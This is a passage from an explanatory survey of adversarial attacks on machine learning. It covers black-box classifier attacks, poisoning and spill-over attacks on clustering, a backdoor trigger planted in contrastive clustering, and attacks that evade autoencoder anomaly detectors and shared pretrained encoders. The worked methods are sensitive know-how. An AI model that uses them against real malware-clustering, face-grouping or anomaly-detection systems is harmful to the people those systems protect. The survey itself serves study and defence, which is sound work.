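*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adds these uses to SimBA one at a time, so their value can be compared. Basic SimBA picks a small patch of the image at random, tries making it brighter or darker, and keeps the change if the target's loss moves the right way. SimBA+ picks patches more often where the surrogate's gradient is large. SimBA++ also takes occasional steps along the surrogate's gradient, using momentum and blurring. LeBA, the full attack, also retrains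 the surrogate as it runs.

Retraining relies on a simple estimate. If a query changes the image from x to x′ and the target's probability for a class from P to P′, the target's gradient in that direction satisfies:

g · (x′ − x) ≈ log P′ − log P

For example, a fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.76 is a change of −0.051 in log-probability. LeBA adjusts the surrogate's weights until its gradient predicts the same change, apart from a difference in overall scale. It also trains the surrogate to match the target's probabilities, which helps less.

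The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 surrogate where the attack uses one.

| Attack | Use of the surrogate | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | None | 1,726.3 | 1,632.4 | 1,119.6 |
| SimBA | None | 874.5 | 873.9 | 423.3 |
| Square Attack | None | 351.9 | 401.4 | 142.3 |
| SimBA+ | Screening | 725.2 | 717.0 | 365.9 |
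| SimBA++ | Screening and gradients | 295.7 | 187.3 | 166.0 |
| LeBA | Screening, gradients and retraining | 243.8 | 178.7 | 145.5 |

All of these attacks succeeded on more than 97% of images except NES, which succeeded on 83% to 88%. Following the surrogate's gradient saved the most queries. Retraining the surrogate cut the remaining queries by 18% on Inception v3, 12% on VGG-16 and 5% on ResNet-50. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, retraining saved no queries (337.8 against 336.6) but slightly raised the success rate. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed slightly fewer queries than LeBA on VGG-16.

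The retrained surrogate stays useful on new images. Yang and colleagues took the weights that LeBA had learned on the first 1,000 images and used them to attack 1,000 new ones without further training. The attack on Inception v3 needed an average of 151.3 queries, down from 183.0 with the original surrogate.

*Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes a simpler hybrid attack that never retrains its surrogate. The attack takes a step along the surrogate's loss gradient and queries the target to check whether the target's loss has risen. If it hasn't, the attack tries the opposite direction. If both fail, it follows gradients of random mixtures of the surrogate's class scores until a step raises the loss, then returns to the loss gradient. The random mixtures confine the search to at most 1,000 dimensions,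 one for each ImageNet class, instead of the image's full 268,203.

This attack, called GFCS, needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3, with at least 98.6% success. LeBA's medians in the same tests were 8 on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception v3; its code crashed on ResNet-50. These medians are far below the averages in the table because the attacks fool the classifier on most images within a few queries but need thousands for a small number. Query counts also depend on an attack's settings. A tenfold larger step cut one competing attack's median on Inception v3 from 275 queries to 36.

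The random mixtures are important when the attacker has only one surrogate. With the loss gradient alone, success fell to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception v3. Using four surrogates raised these figures to 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%, which is further evidence that ensembles help.

### Dependence on similar models and on queries

Most of these results come from targets and surrogates that were trained on the same task with the same images. Even then, the similarity between the two models makes a large difference. The ResNet-152 surrogate's gradient worked best on ResNet-50, which is from the same family, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 four times as often as it fooled ViT. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on a given target.

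*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured this dependence on 60 detectors of AI-generated or manipulated images, testing 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. Transfer was more common between detectors with the same underlying network or the same training data, and which mattered more depended on the attack. Even when one surrogate's success rate or the average across surrogates was low, another surrogate could still work well. Defenders therefore can't show that a system is safe by keeping its design secret and testing it against a single surrogate.

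Services can also restrict what an attacker learns, for example by returning only labels. LeBA and GFCS then no longer work as described. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether an attacker would realistically have both class scores and a good surrogate. Dong and colleagues wrongly describe the 2016 attack as needing the target's full confidence scores, but Papernot and colleagues deliberately discarded the scores that Amazon returned.

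Dong and colleagues' other complaint is harder to dismiss: training a substitute for an ImageNet classifier would take an enormous number of queries. The classifiers attacked in 2016 had at most 43 classes and took small images, and Papernot and colleagues themselves expect larger inputs and more complex models to make the attack harder. Quotas and fees add to the difficulty. A provider could also look for suspicious patterns of queries, although an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

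How much a query quota hinders an attacker depends on how many inputs they want to alter. The attack on Google's classifier used 2,000 queries to train a substitute, then used that substitute to alter 10,000 images. GFCS needs only a few queries for a typical image, but it has to query the target again for each new image.

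## Clustering: attacks on algorithms without a usable gradient

Many clustering algorithms, which group similar items without labels, have no useful gradient. Security analysts use these algorithms to sort malware into families and spot copied Android apps. An attacker can train a substitute model when a target's gradient is hidden, but may know every detail of one of these clustering algorithms and still be unable to calculate which way to change an item.

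### What counts as success

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes two goals an attacker can have without true labels. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker alters a few items to move them into a chosen cluster while trying to leave the rest of the grouping unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker makes the whole grouping as bad as possible, for example by merging or splitting clusters. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) adds spill-over, in which the attacker alters one item so that other, untouched items change cluster.

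Traditional clustering algorithms fit their clusters to the same data they group, so anyone who alters an item also alters the model. For these algorithms, there is therefore no distinction between attacking a finished model and poisoning its training data.

The attacker also needs a way to measure the damage. Comparing cluster names doesn't work, because the names are arbitrary and may change from one run to the next. Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of items instead. Let Y be a table with one row per item and a 1 in the column of the item's cluster. YYᵀ then has a 1 for every pair of items that share a cluster. With Y′ for the grouping after the attack, the distance between the two groupings is:

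d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so d² is twice the number of pairs that were in the same cluster and are now in different clusters, or the reverse. If s of n items move from one of two clusters to the other, d² = 2s(n − s).

Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, note that this measure can stop rising as more items move. With five items, it is 8 if one moves and 12 if either two or three move. They treat this as a defect, but it is reasonable with two clusters because the clusters' names don't matter, so three items switching sides gives the same grouping as the other two switching.

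### How moving one point reassigns another

The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With two clusters and the points 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9, the algorithm groups 0, 2 and 4 around a centre at 2, and 6 and 9 around a centre at 7.5. The boundary lies halfway between the centres, at 4.75.

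Now the attacker slides the 9 to the left and reruns k-means from the old centres.

| Position of the moved point | Right-hand centre | Boundary | Cluster of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5 | 4.75 | left |
| 8 | 7 | 4.5 | left |
| 7 | 6.5 | 4.25 | left |
| 5 | 5.5, then 5 | 3.75, then 3 | right |

In the last row, the boundary moves past the point at 4, which joins the right-hand cluster even though the attacker did not change it. The left-hand centre then drops from 2 to 1, the right-hand centre settles at 5, and the algorithm stops.

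The point at 4 switches clusters as soon as the moved point passes 6. Until then no label changes, so the number of reassigned points has a derivative of zero, and at 6 that number jumps. Between reassignments the centres move smoothly, and the boundary shifts by 0.25 for every unit the moved point travels. An attacker who can see the centres could therefore use the distance from the point at 4 to the boundary as a surrogate loss, at least until the next reassignment. An attacker who sees only the labels can't tell how close that point is to switching.

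The result also depends on where k-means starts. If the algorithm tries many starting centres and keeps the grouping with the smallest total squared distance, the point at 4 switches groups when the moved point passes 8 instead of 6. Because of this sensitivity, Biggio and colleagues consider it almost impossible to predict reliably how k-means will respond to altered data.

Convex clustering avoids that problem because it has only one solution. It gives each item xᵢ a representative yᵢ and, in one dimension with equal weights, solves:

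minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² + γ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The second term pulls the representatives together, and items whose representatives coincide form a cluster. The labels still change in jumps. Zheng and Li used one measurement from each of 100 iris flowers and shifted five of the values by the same amount. No label changed for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers switched at once, so at least one of them had not been shifted. As the shift became more negative, the number of switched flowers peaked and then fell to 40, so a bigger perturbation can also do less damage.

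Zheng and Li also prove a condition under which the grouping can't change. For the points 0, 2, 10 and 14, the condition holds if the third point lies anywhere between 8.8 and 22.7, but the user has to choose a suitable γ for the altered data. If γ stays at 2, it holds only for positions from 10 to 18.

### Building bridges between clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The user then cuts the resulting tree at some height to get separate groups. A slight change to one item can alter an early merge and the later merges that depend on it, so this method has no useful gradient either.

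An attacker who knows the algorithm can exploit its rules. In single-linkage clustering, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members, so one new item placed in the gap between them can join the clusters. Biggio and colleagues call such an item a bridge. If the data form k clusters, their attacker considers only k − 1 positions, one in each gap where the cluster tree was cut, and adds bridges one at a time.

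The bridges mostly broke clusters up. To separate two bridged clusters, the algorithm has to cut the tree lower, which also splits items that belong together. When attack items made up 1% of a set of handwritten digits, one original cluster ended up split across about 34 clusters. On malware data with 5% attack items, the worst-hit cluster was split across as many as 2.8 on average.

That last figure came from a smoothed version of the attack, which replaces each yes-or-no cluster membership with an estimated probability. When the attack instead ran the real algorithm on every candidate and kept the best one, the cluster spread over only 1.5. The real objective changes in jumps, so adding a bridge doesn't improve it if two large clusters will merge only after the attacker adds a few more.

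These experiments assumed full knowledge of the data and the algorithm. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and Wressnegger, 2018) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour, and found that injecting a very small percentage of samples could significantly compromise it.

### The spill-over attack

Chhabra and colleagues assume that the attacker has the data and can obtain the clusters for an altered version, but doesn't know which algorithm produces them. The attack works on two clusters at a time. The attacker picks the item in the first cluster that is closest to the centre of the second, since it probably lies near the boundary, and looks for a change to that item that maximises d.

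To choose each change, the attacker first tries a set of perturbations spread over the permitted range and reclusters the data for each. The attacker then fits a smooth surface through the measured values of d, uses it to pick the next perturbation, and refits it after every trial. Chhabra and colleagues report that this worked much better than a genetic algorithm or simulated annealing, two common randomised search methods.

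The altered item must not stand out, or the defender could delete it. Chhabra and colleagues measure this with Mahalanobis depth, which for a single feature and a single cluster is 1/(1 + z²), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The depth is 0.5 at one standard deviation from the mean and 0.1 at three. They add the depths for all clusters, and for data with many features they use the feature with the lowest total. They limit the perturbation so that the altered item is deeper than at least 10% of the data.

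They tested the attack on k-means and on Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters.

| Algorithm | Data | Attacked cluster | Items in it | Items that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Digits, 8 by 8 pixels | 4s, towards 1s | 181 | 24 |
| Ward | Digits, 8 by 8 pixels | 9s, towards 8s | 164 | 21 |
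| Ward | MNIST | 4s, towards 1s | 192 | 11 |
| Ward | MNIST | 3s, towards 2s | 176 | 2 |
| k-means | Wheat seeds | Rosa, towards Kama | 79 | 2 |
| k-means | Hand postures | Grabbing, towards pointing | 209 | 5 |

The k-means counts include the altered item, so only one unaltered seed and four unaltered postures switched clusters. The counts for Ward's method appear to include it too.

The numbers for k-means are small because its centres move little when one item leaves a cluster. If an item x leaves a cluster of n items with centre c, the centre moves away from x by (x − c)/(n − 1). In the wheat data, that is 1/78 of the altered seed's distance from the centre, so only seeds very close to the boundary can change cluster as a result. Ward's method can reassign a whole branch of its tree at once, which may explain its larger numbers.

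Chhabra and colleagues use this shift to prove that spill-over can happen in k-means, provided that some other item lies close enough to the boundary. A given dataset may not contain such an item. A second theorem shows that spill-over can still happen, but not that it must, when the attacker knows how the algorithm measures distance only to within a certain margin of error.

### A search that uses only queries

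Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, let the attacker alter many items at once. The attacker looks for a perturbation ε that minimises:

AMI(original grouping, new grouping) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖∞

AMI stands for adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The second term penalises the number of altered values multiplied by the largest change. The attacker may alter only selected items and may not change any value by more than a set limit.

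The search is a genetic algorithm that makes one query per round:

1. Pick an earlier perturbation at random, favouring those with low objective values.
2. Mix it with the latest perturbation, value by value.
3. Add random noise to about 5% of the values, reset a few to zero and clip the result to the limit.
4. Recluster the altered data, compute the objective and keep the new perturbation for later rounds.

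In the first step, the attacker picks a perturbation with probability proportional to e raised to minus its objective value. In a choice between two perturbations with values of 0.4 and 0.9, the attacker has a 62% chance of picking the first.

This search was slow on its own, so Cinà and colleagues adapted an idea from FGSM to restrict its direction. For each feature, the attacker compares the averages of the two clusters and allows only changes towards the target cluster. The sign of the difference between the averages replaces the gradient's sign.

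Both this attack and the spill-over attack follow the general attack loop, but without a gradient, so the attacker learns less from each test. One backward pass would show how every feature affects the objective, whereas each test here returns a single grouping and requires clustering the whole dataset again.

Cinà and colleagues used 110 queries per attack in their main experiments. They clustered 1,600 FashionMNIST pictures of boots and shirts, 1,600 CIFAR-10 images represented by a neural network's features, and 1,400 newsgroup posts about baseball and guns. As they allowed more noise, AMI fell steadily for Ward's method, k-means and spectral clustering, which groups items by their links in a similarity graph. Combining several runs of k-means or spectral clustering on the newsgroup posts didn't stop the attack.

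They also repeated the spill-over experiments, altering one item under the same limit on the largest change. The table gives the number of items that switched, with the number of altered features in brackets. The genetic search figures for digits are averages over 20 runs.

| Data | Spill-over attack | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s towards 2s | 2 (413) | 12 (30) |
| MNIST, 4s towards 1s | 11 (152) | 12 (75) |
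| Digits, 8 by 8 pixels, 4s towards 1s | 24 (14) | 24 (7) |
| Wheat seeds | 2 (7) | 2 (3) |
| Hand postures | 5 (9) | 5 (1) |

In the first row, the gradient-free search missed ten items that could have switched under the same limit. The spill-over attack also produced impossible images, with some pixels brighter than white. Clipping the pixel values to the valid range reduced the count from 11 to 9 in the second row and from 24 to 21 in the third. The genetic search, however, has no rule to keep the altered item from looking like an outlier.

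Cinà and colleagues prove that their search will almost surely find the best permitted perturbation if it runs forever. Random guessing has the same guarantee, and we can infer little from it about how well the search does in 110 queries. When the search uses the added direction, the proof covers only perturbations that point towards the target cluster.

### Transfer between clustering algorithms

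If a perturbation works on several algorithms, the attacker can run the search on a local algorithm and send only the successful candidates to the target. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* tested whether perturbations transfer between k-means, Ward's method, complete-linkage clustering and a Gaussian mixture model, using images of 1s and 4s. The researchers made 25 adversarial images against each algorithm and tried them on the other three, and every image changed cluster in every test.

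The perfect score probably overstates how well such attacks transfer. Pixels in these images range from 0 to 16, but the attack could change each by up to 40, more than twice the difference between black and white. The paper describes the test as a worst case and predicts less transfer with a lower limit. The attack also gave no good results on spectral clustering.

Cinà and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one sample of FashionMNIST images transferred to another sample and damaged its clustering. Perturbations made against k-means also lowered the accuracy of several classifiers.

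### Deep clustering brings the gradient back

Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each image into a set of probabilities, one per cluster. Its users train the network once and then leave it unchanged, so an altered image no longer affects how the model groups the others. The attack then looks much like one on a classifier. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, write C(x) for the probabilities and solve:

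maximise ‖C(x) − C(x + δ)‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This objective needs no true label and has a gradient almost everywhere. Chhabra and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce the perturbations instead of optimising each image separately. They describe this as a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the probabilities. However, training the generator by backpropagation requires the target's derivatives, so the attacker would have to estimate them or use a surrogate. The query count, which runs to thousands for most models, also understates how many images the attacker submits, because each query is a batch of 256.

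The table shows clustering accuracy before and after the attack. Researchers compute this accuracy by matching the clusters to the true classes, which the attacker does not need to know. Both datasets have ten classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% → 10% | 85% → 12% |
| MiCE | 83% → 44% | 62% → 43% |
| NNM | 84% → 41% | 81% → 25% |
| SCAN | 82% → 48% | 79% → 22% |
| SPICE | 92% → 36% | 94% → 16% |
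| RUC | 90% → 33% | 87% → 30% |

Most of the altered images ended up in a few large clusters. With SPICE on STL-10, for example, most went into the cat cluster. RUC's designers had trained it to resist attack and tested it with FGSM and BIM, but the new attack needed only somewhat larger perturbations to fool it than to fool the others. An anomaly detector caught 12% to 19% of the altered images on average. In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) reviewed 86 papers and found a general shortage of defences for unsupervised models.

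Perturbations transferred well between most of these models, but not between SPICE and CC in either direction. This is further reason to doubt that the perfect transfer in the digit experiment is typical.

Chhabra and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person and returns only cluster labels. They trained CC as a surrogate on a public set of face images, altered 280 photographs of 28 people and uploaded them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the service's clusters and the real people fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. The surrogate had trained on the same photographs, which an outside attacker might not have.

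Neural encoders can also make clustering easier to poison. Contrastive clustering trains an encoder on pairs of altered copies, such as different crops of an image. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) add a small pattern to a few unlabelled training images. The pattern survives in both copies, so the network learns to treat it as meaningful. The trained model groups clean images much as before, but puts images with the pattern in the wrong clusters. Training a new network on the old one's outputs, using a small set of clean images, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

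## Autoencoders and embedding models: gradient attacks without labels

The encoders used for deep clustering are one example of neural networks that learn without labels but still have gradients. An attacker can use those gradients to change an input's representation, also called its embedding or latent code.

An autoencoder combines an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called a code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, usually with a mean and a spread for each number. Contrastive encoders learn to give altered copies of one image similar codes and different images dissimilar ones. Image–text encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match images with their captions in the same way, so they can label a photograph by finding the closest caption.

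Researchers have studied these models unevenly. Of the 86 papers that Mohus and Li reviewed, 25 (29%) covered autoencoders, 14 (16%) covered classifiers combined with unsupervised learning, and 10 (12%) covered clustering. Only four of the 14 classifier papers examined the classifier's own robustness. The review has no separate category for contrastive or image–text encoders, and its search ended in August 2022.

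### Replacing the label with a distance

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's attacks on encoders replace the loss with a distance between representations. With E(x) for the representation of x, the untargeted version is:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In the targeted version, xₜ is the input whose representation the attacker wants to match:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(xₜ)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

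The best distance depends on the model.

| Model | Typical objective |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Minimise the ℓ2 distance to the target's code |
| Variational autoencoder | Minimise the KL divergence from the target's distribution |
| Contrastive encoder | Maximise the contrastive loss |
| Image–text encoder | Maximise the cosine similarity to a chosen caption, or minimise the distance to a chosen image |

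KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same spread σ, it is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. If the means differ by 1, the divergence is 2 for σ = 0.5 but only 0.125 for σ = 2, so the same gap gives a larger divergence where the encoder assigns a narrower range of codes.

The contrastive loss compares an image's representation z with that of another copy of the same image, z⁺, and those of other images, z⁻:

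L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the copy and 0.1 to one other image gives a loss of 0.18. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss rises to 1.04, and the encoder places the image closer to the other image than to its copy.

### One step on a two-dimensional encoder

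Suppose an encoder computes E(x) = (2x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁). The input (0.5, 0.5) has the code (1.5, 0), and the attacker may change each input value by at most 0.1. An untargeted PGD attack first adds a small random perturbation, here (0.02, 0.01), because the gradient of the squared distance from the original code is zero at the original input. The code becomes (1.55, −0.01), and the gradient is now (0.22, 0.08). Both entries are positive, so a step of 0.1 raises both input values, and projection brings them back to (0.6, 0.6). The code is then (1.8, 0), which is 0.3 from the original code.

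A random start of (0.01, −0.02) gives a gradient of (0.06, −0.06) instead. The step leads to (0.6, 0.4), whose code is only 0.224 from the original's. Further steps don't help, because the gradient there still points out of the permitted square. The attacker has to restart to find the better corner, even though the encoder is linear.

For a targeted attack, let the target input be (0.9, 0.2), whose code (2, −0.7) is 0.86 away from the original code. The attack needs no random start because the gradient at the original input is already nonzero, at (−3.4, 0.4). The attacker moves against the gradient to (0.6, 0.4), which reduces the distance to the target's code to 0.64.

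### Matching the representation of another image

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) ran the targeted attack on ImageNet classifiers. The attack used no labels, although the networks had learned from them. For each pair of images, a source and a guide, they used L-BFGS to change the source so that its values at one hidden layer were as close as possible to the guide's. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 levels out of 255.

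The attack removed on average 88% of the distance between source and guide at CaffeNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 values. With a limit of 5 levels, it still removed 68%. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs and never kept the source's label. On average, 54% of the images also fooled other networks, though usually not into giving the guide's label.

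The altered images' representations did not look unusual. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the three training images closest to the altered image in the hidden layer were also the three closest to the guide. A defender looking for odd representations would therefore find little. Images altered only to get a wrong label stood out more in the same tests.

These results also bear on the theory that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and repeated the optimisation, the attack removed no more than about 20% of the distance, so the full attack must exploit the network's curvature. The attack also worked on an untrained CaffeNet with ordinary random weights, where it removed 74% of the distance at the same layer.

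The method worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where the researchers sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at the last hidden layer of a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made ℓ2 distance in that layer a poor measure of similarity.

### Making an autoencoder rebuild the wrong image

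An attack on an autoencoder succeeds if the autoencoder reconstructs a slightly altered picture of one thing as a picture of another. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a practical case in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker persuades the sender to share what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's latent code into a request for money.

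Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to bring the output itself closer to the target image, but this only blurred it. They then attacked the code:

minimise Δ(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)) + C · ‖δ‖

Δ is the KL divergence for VAEs and the ℓ2 distance for ordinary autoencoders. A larger C favours a smaller perturbation. When attacking a classifier, one can search for the value of C at which the label just changes, but a reconstruction has no label and so no such threshold. Tabacof and colleagues instead tried 100 values of C for each of 25 image pairs and plotted the size of the perturbation against the distance between output and target.

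In the plots, similarity to the target increased almost linearly with distortion until the altered image's code matched the target's. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstruction almost unchanged. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST digits were much more resistant than models trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Tabacof and colleagues found the same nearly linear relationship in classifiers' logits, but not in their probabilities, which fits what Carlini and Wagner had observed.

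Kos and colleagues compared three attacks on a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose training includes a second network that judges whether its outputs look real. The first attack trains a classifier on the latent codes and fools that classifier. The second tries to match the target's reconstruction, and the third the target's latent code. The table gives the average ℓ2 perturbation and the time needed for 1,000 images.

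| Attack | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Fool a classifier of the codes | 3.36 in 277 s | 1.77 in 274 s |
| Match the reconstruction | 3.68 in 734 s | 2.36 in 895 s |
| Match the code | 2.96 in 236 s | 2.80 in 242 s |

The classifier attack failed on SVHN at every setting the researchers tried, so its small perturbations there are not an advantage. Matching the reconstruction is slow because every step must also run the decoder.

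On SVHN, about 85 of 100 images came out as convincing zeros when the attack matched a zero's code, compared with about 5 when it matched the reconstruction. The two methods did about equally well on MNIST, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, matching the reconstruction gave better results with smaller perturbations. Attacking the output therefore doesn't always fail, although it did for Tabacof and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average length of 1.76 to make an ordinary digit classifier output a chosen label, and even the best MNIST attack on an autoencoder used perturbations about 1.7 times that long. This supports the view that autoencoders are harder to fool, although Kos and colleagues did not search for the smallest perturbation.

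The untargeted attack usually failed. It minimised the perturbation's size minus the distance between the codes of the original and perturbed images. Because that distance can keep growing, the search produced images that no longer resembled the original. A fixed limit on the perturbation's size, as in PGD, prevents this.

Some researchers use the same loss to protect photographs. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters a photo so that image-to-video software can't process it properly. It minimises the distance between the photo's features and those of an unrelated target image, at many layers of both the generator's VAE and the network that produces the video. According to the paper, two earlier protection tools left visible traces of the target image's texture in the background.

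### Lowering the error that reveals an anomaly

Some anomaly detectors use an autoencoder trained only on normal data. It should rebuild normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. With R(x) for the reconstruction, the attacker starts from an abnormal input and solves:

minimise ‖(x + δ) − R(x + δ)‖₂² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

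The input appears twice, once directly and once through the autoencoder, and the gradient has to account for both.

For example, two sensors might normally agree, and a simple autoencoder might replace both readings with their average. The error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Readings of 5 and 2 give an error of 4.5, above the alarm threshold of 2. The gradient is (3, −3), so the attacker lowers the first reading and raises the second. After two steps of 0.3, the readings are 4.4 and 2.6, the error is 1.62 and the alarm stays off.

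In this linear case, the attacker can lower the error only by making the readings more normal. A deep autoencoder may also reconstruct some abnormal inputs accurately, and gradient descent can search for these. Either attack is useless if it removes what the attacker wants to hide. An attacker who wants a faulty part to pass inspection must either keep the perturbation budget small enough to leave the fault in place or freeze the pixels that show it.

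Defenders also use autoencoders to protect classifiers. *FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018) describes one such defence, MagNet, which combines detectors with autoencoders that move altered images closer to natural ones. The paper reports that MagNet worked against attackers who knew its design but not its weights. An attacker who knows the weights can add the reconstruction error to the classifier's loss and lower both together. Attackers can also target an autoencoder-based detector before deployment, and Mohus and Li cite a case in which the attacker injects samples into the training data.

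### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training can also be done without labels if the attack it uses doesn't need them. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduces a method called RoCL, which makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image. It runs PGD on one copy to raise its contrastive loss, so that the encoder confuses it with other images. It then trains the encoder to give both copies and the attacked version similar representations.

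They did use labels to measure robustness. They froze each contrastive encoder, trained a linear classifier on its representations and attacked the encoder and classifier together. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. SimCLR is ordinary contrastive training, and TRADES is another form of adversarial training with labels. All the adversarial training used only ℓ∞ attacks.

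| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ1 attack, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with labels | 81.6% | 44.5% | 55.7% |
| TRADES, with labels | 77.0% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 25.8% |
| RoCL | 83.7% | 40.3% | 76.2% |
| RoCL, with an adversarially trained linear classifier | 80.4% | 47.7% | 75.1% |

Ordinary contrastive training gave almost no protection, while RoCL protected almost as well as training with labels. Against types of attack not used in training, RoCL beat PGD training with labels in three of four tests. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

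Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the distance used during training. Replacing the contrastive loss in the training attack with cosine similarity cut it to 9.3%, and replacing it with Manhattan (ℓ1) distance cut it to 21.1%. Mean squared error did nearly as well as the contrastive loss under attack (40.1%) and better on clean images (88.4%), though Kim and colleagues call the contrastive loss the most effective.

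Label-free adversarial examples from RoCL also reportedly transferred well to a PGD-trained classifier. They reduced its accuracy to 47.3%, while label-based examples made with the same encoder reduced it only to 69.8%. Doubling the perturbation budget left accuracy on the label-free examples almost unchanged, at 47.4%. A larger budget should lower accuracy further, so part of the drop may come from the random cropping and recolouring rather than the perturbation.

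Vigouroux and Picard trained two autoencoders against each other on MNIST. The first altered each image as little as possible while keeping the second's reconstruction error above a threshold, and the second learned to recover the original. They then trained a classifier on the second autoencoder's codes. An ℓ∞ version of DeepFool fooled the classifier on only 4.1% of images in 50 steps, but on 89.2% in 200 steps, though with large perturbations.

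### One encoder, many systems

Companies and researchers often download a public encoder and train a small model, called a head, on top of it for their own task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads the same encoder and prepares inputs that fool any system using it, without knowing the system's task. Because users did not control the encoder's original training, they can defend themselves only when they adapt it.

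If the altered input has exactly the same representation as the target, every head that uses only that representation gives both inputs the same output. In practice, the match is approximate. A linear head can choose between two classes by the sign of the score v·z + b, where z is the representation. If the altered input's representation is within η of the target's, the two scores differ by at most ‖v‖₂η. With ‖v‖₂ = 2 and η = 0.1, the head gives both inputs the same label whenever the target's score is more than 0.2 from zero. A head that is very sensitive to small differences may still give them different labels.

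Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tested the threat on ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, nine of them without labels. For each encoder, they trained a generator to perturb each image so that its representation moves to that of one chosen "threat image". The table shows how often the final classifier gave the altered image the same label as the threat image, averaged over the ten encoders.

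| Images used to train the generator | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The attack worked without access to the classifier's task, but less reliably when the attacker's images differed from the user's. In the weakest combination, success ranged from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. On CLIP, success ranged from 68% to 100% across nine combinations of datasets. Lei and colleagues do not give a number for the perturbation limit, which makes these rates hard to compare with those of other attacks.

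The attack also needs a separate perturbation for each image. Using one fixed perturbation for all images reduced average success on Animals-10 from almost 100% to 9%.

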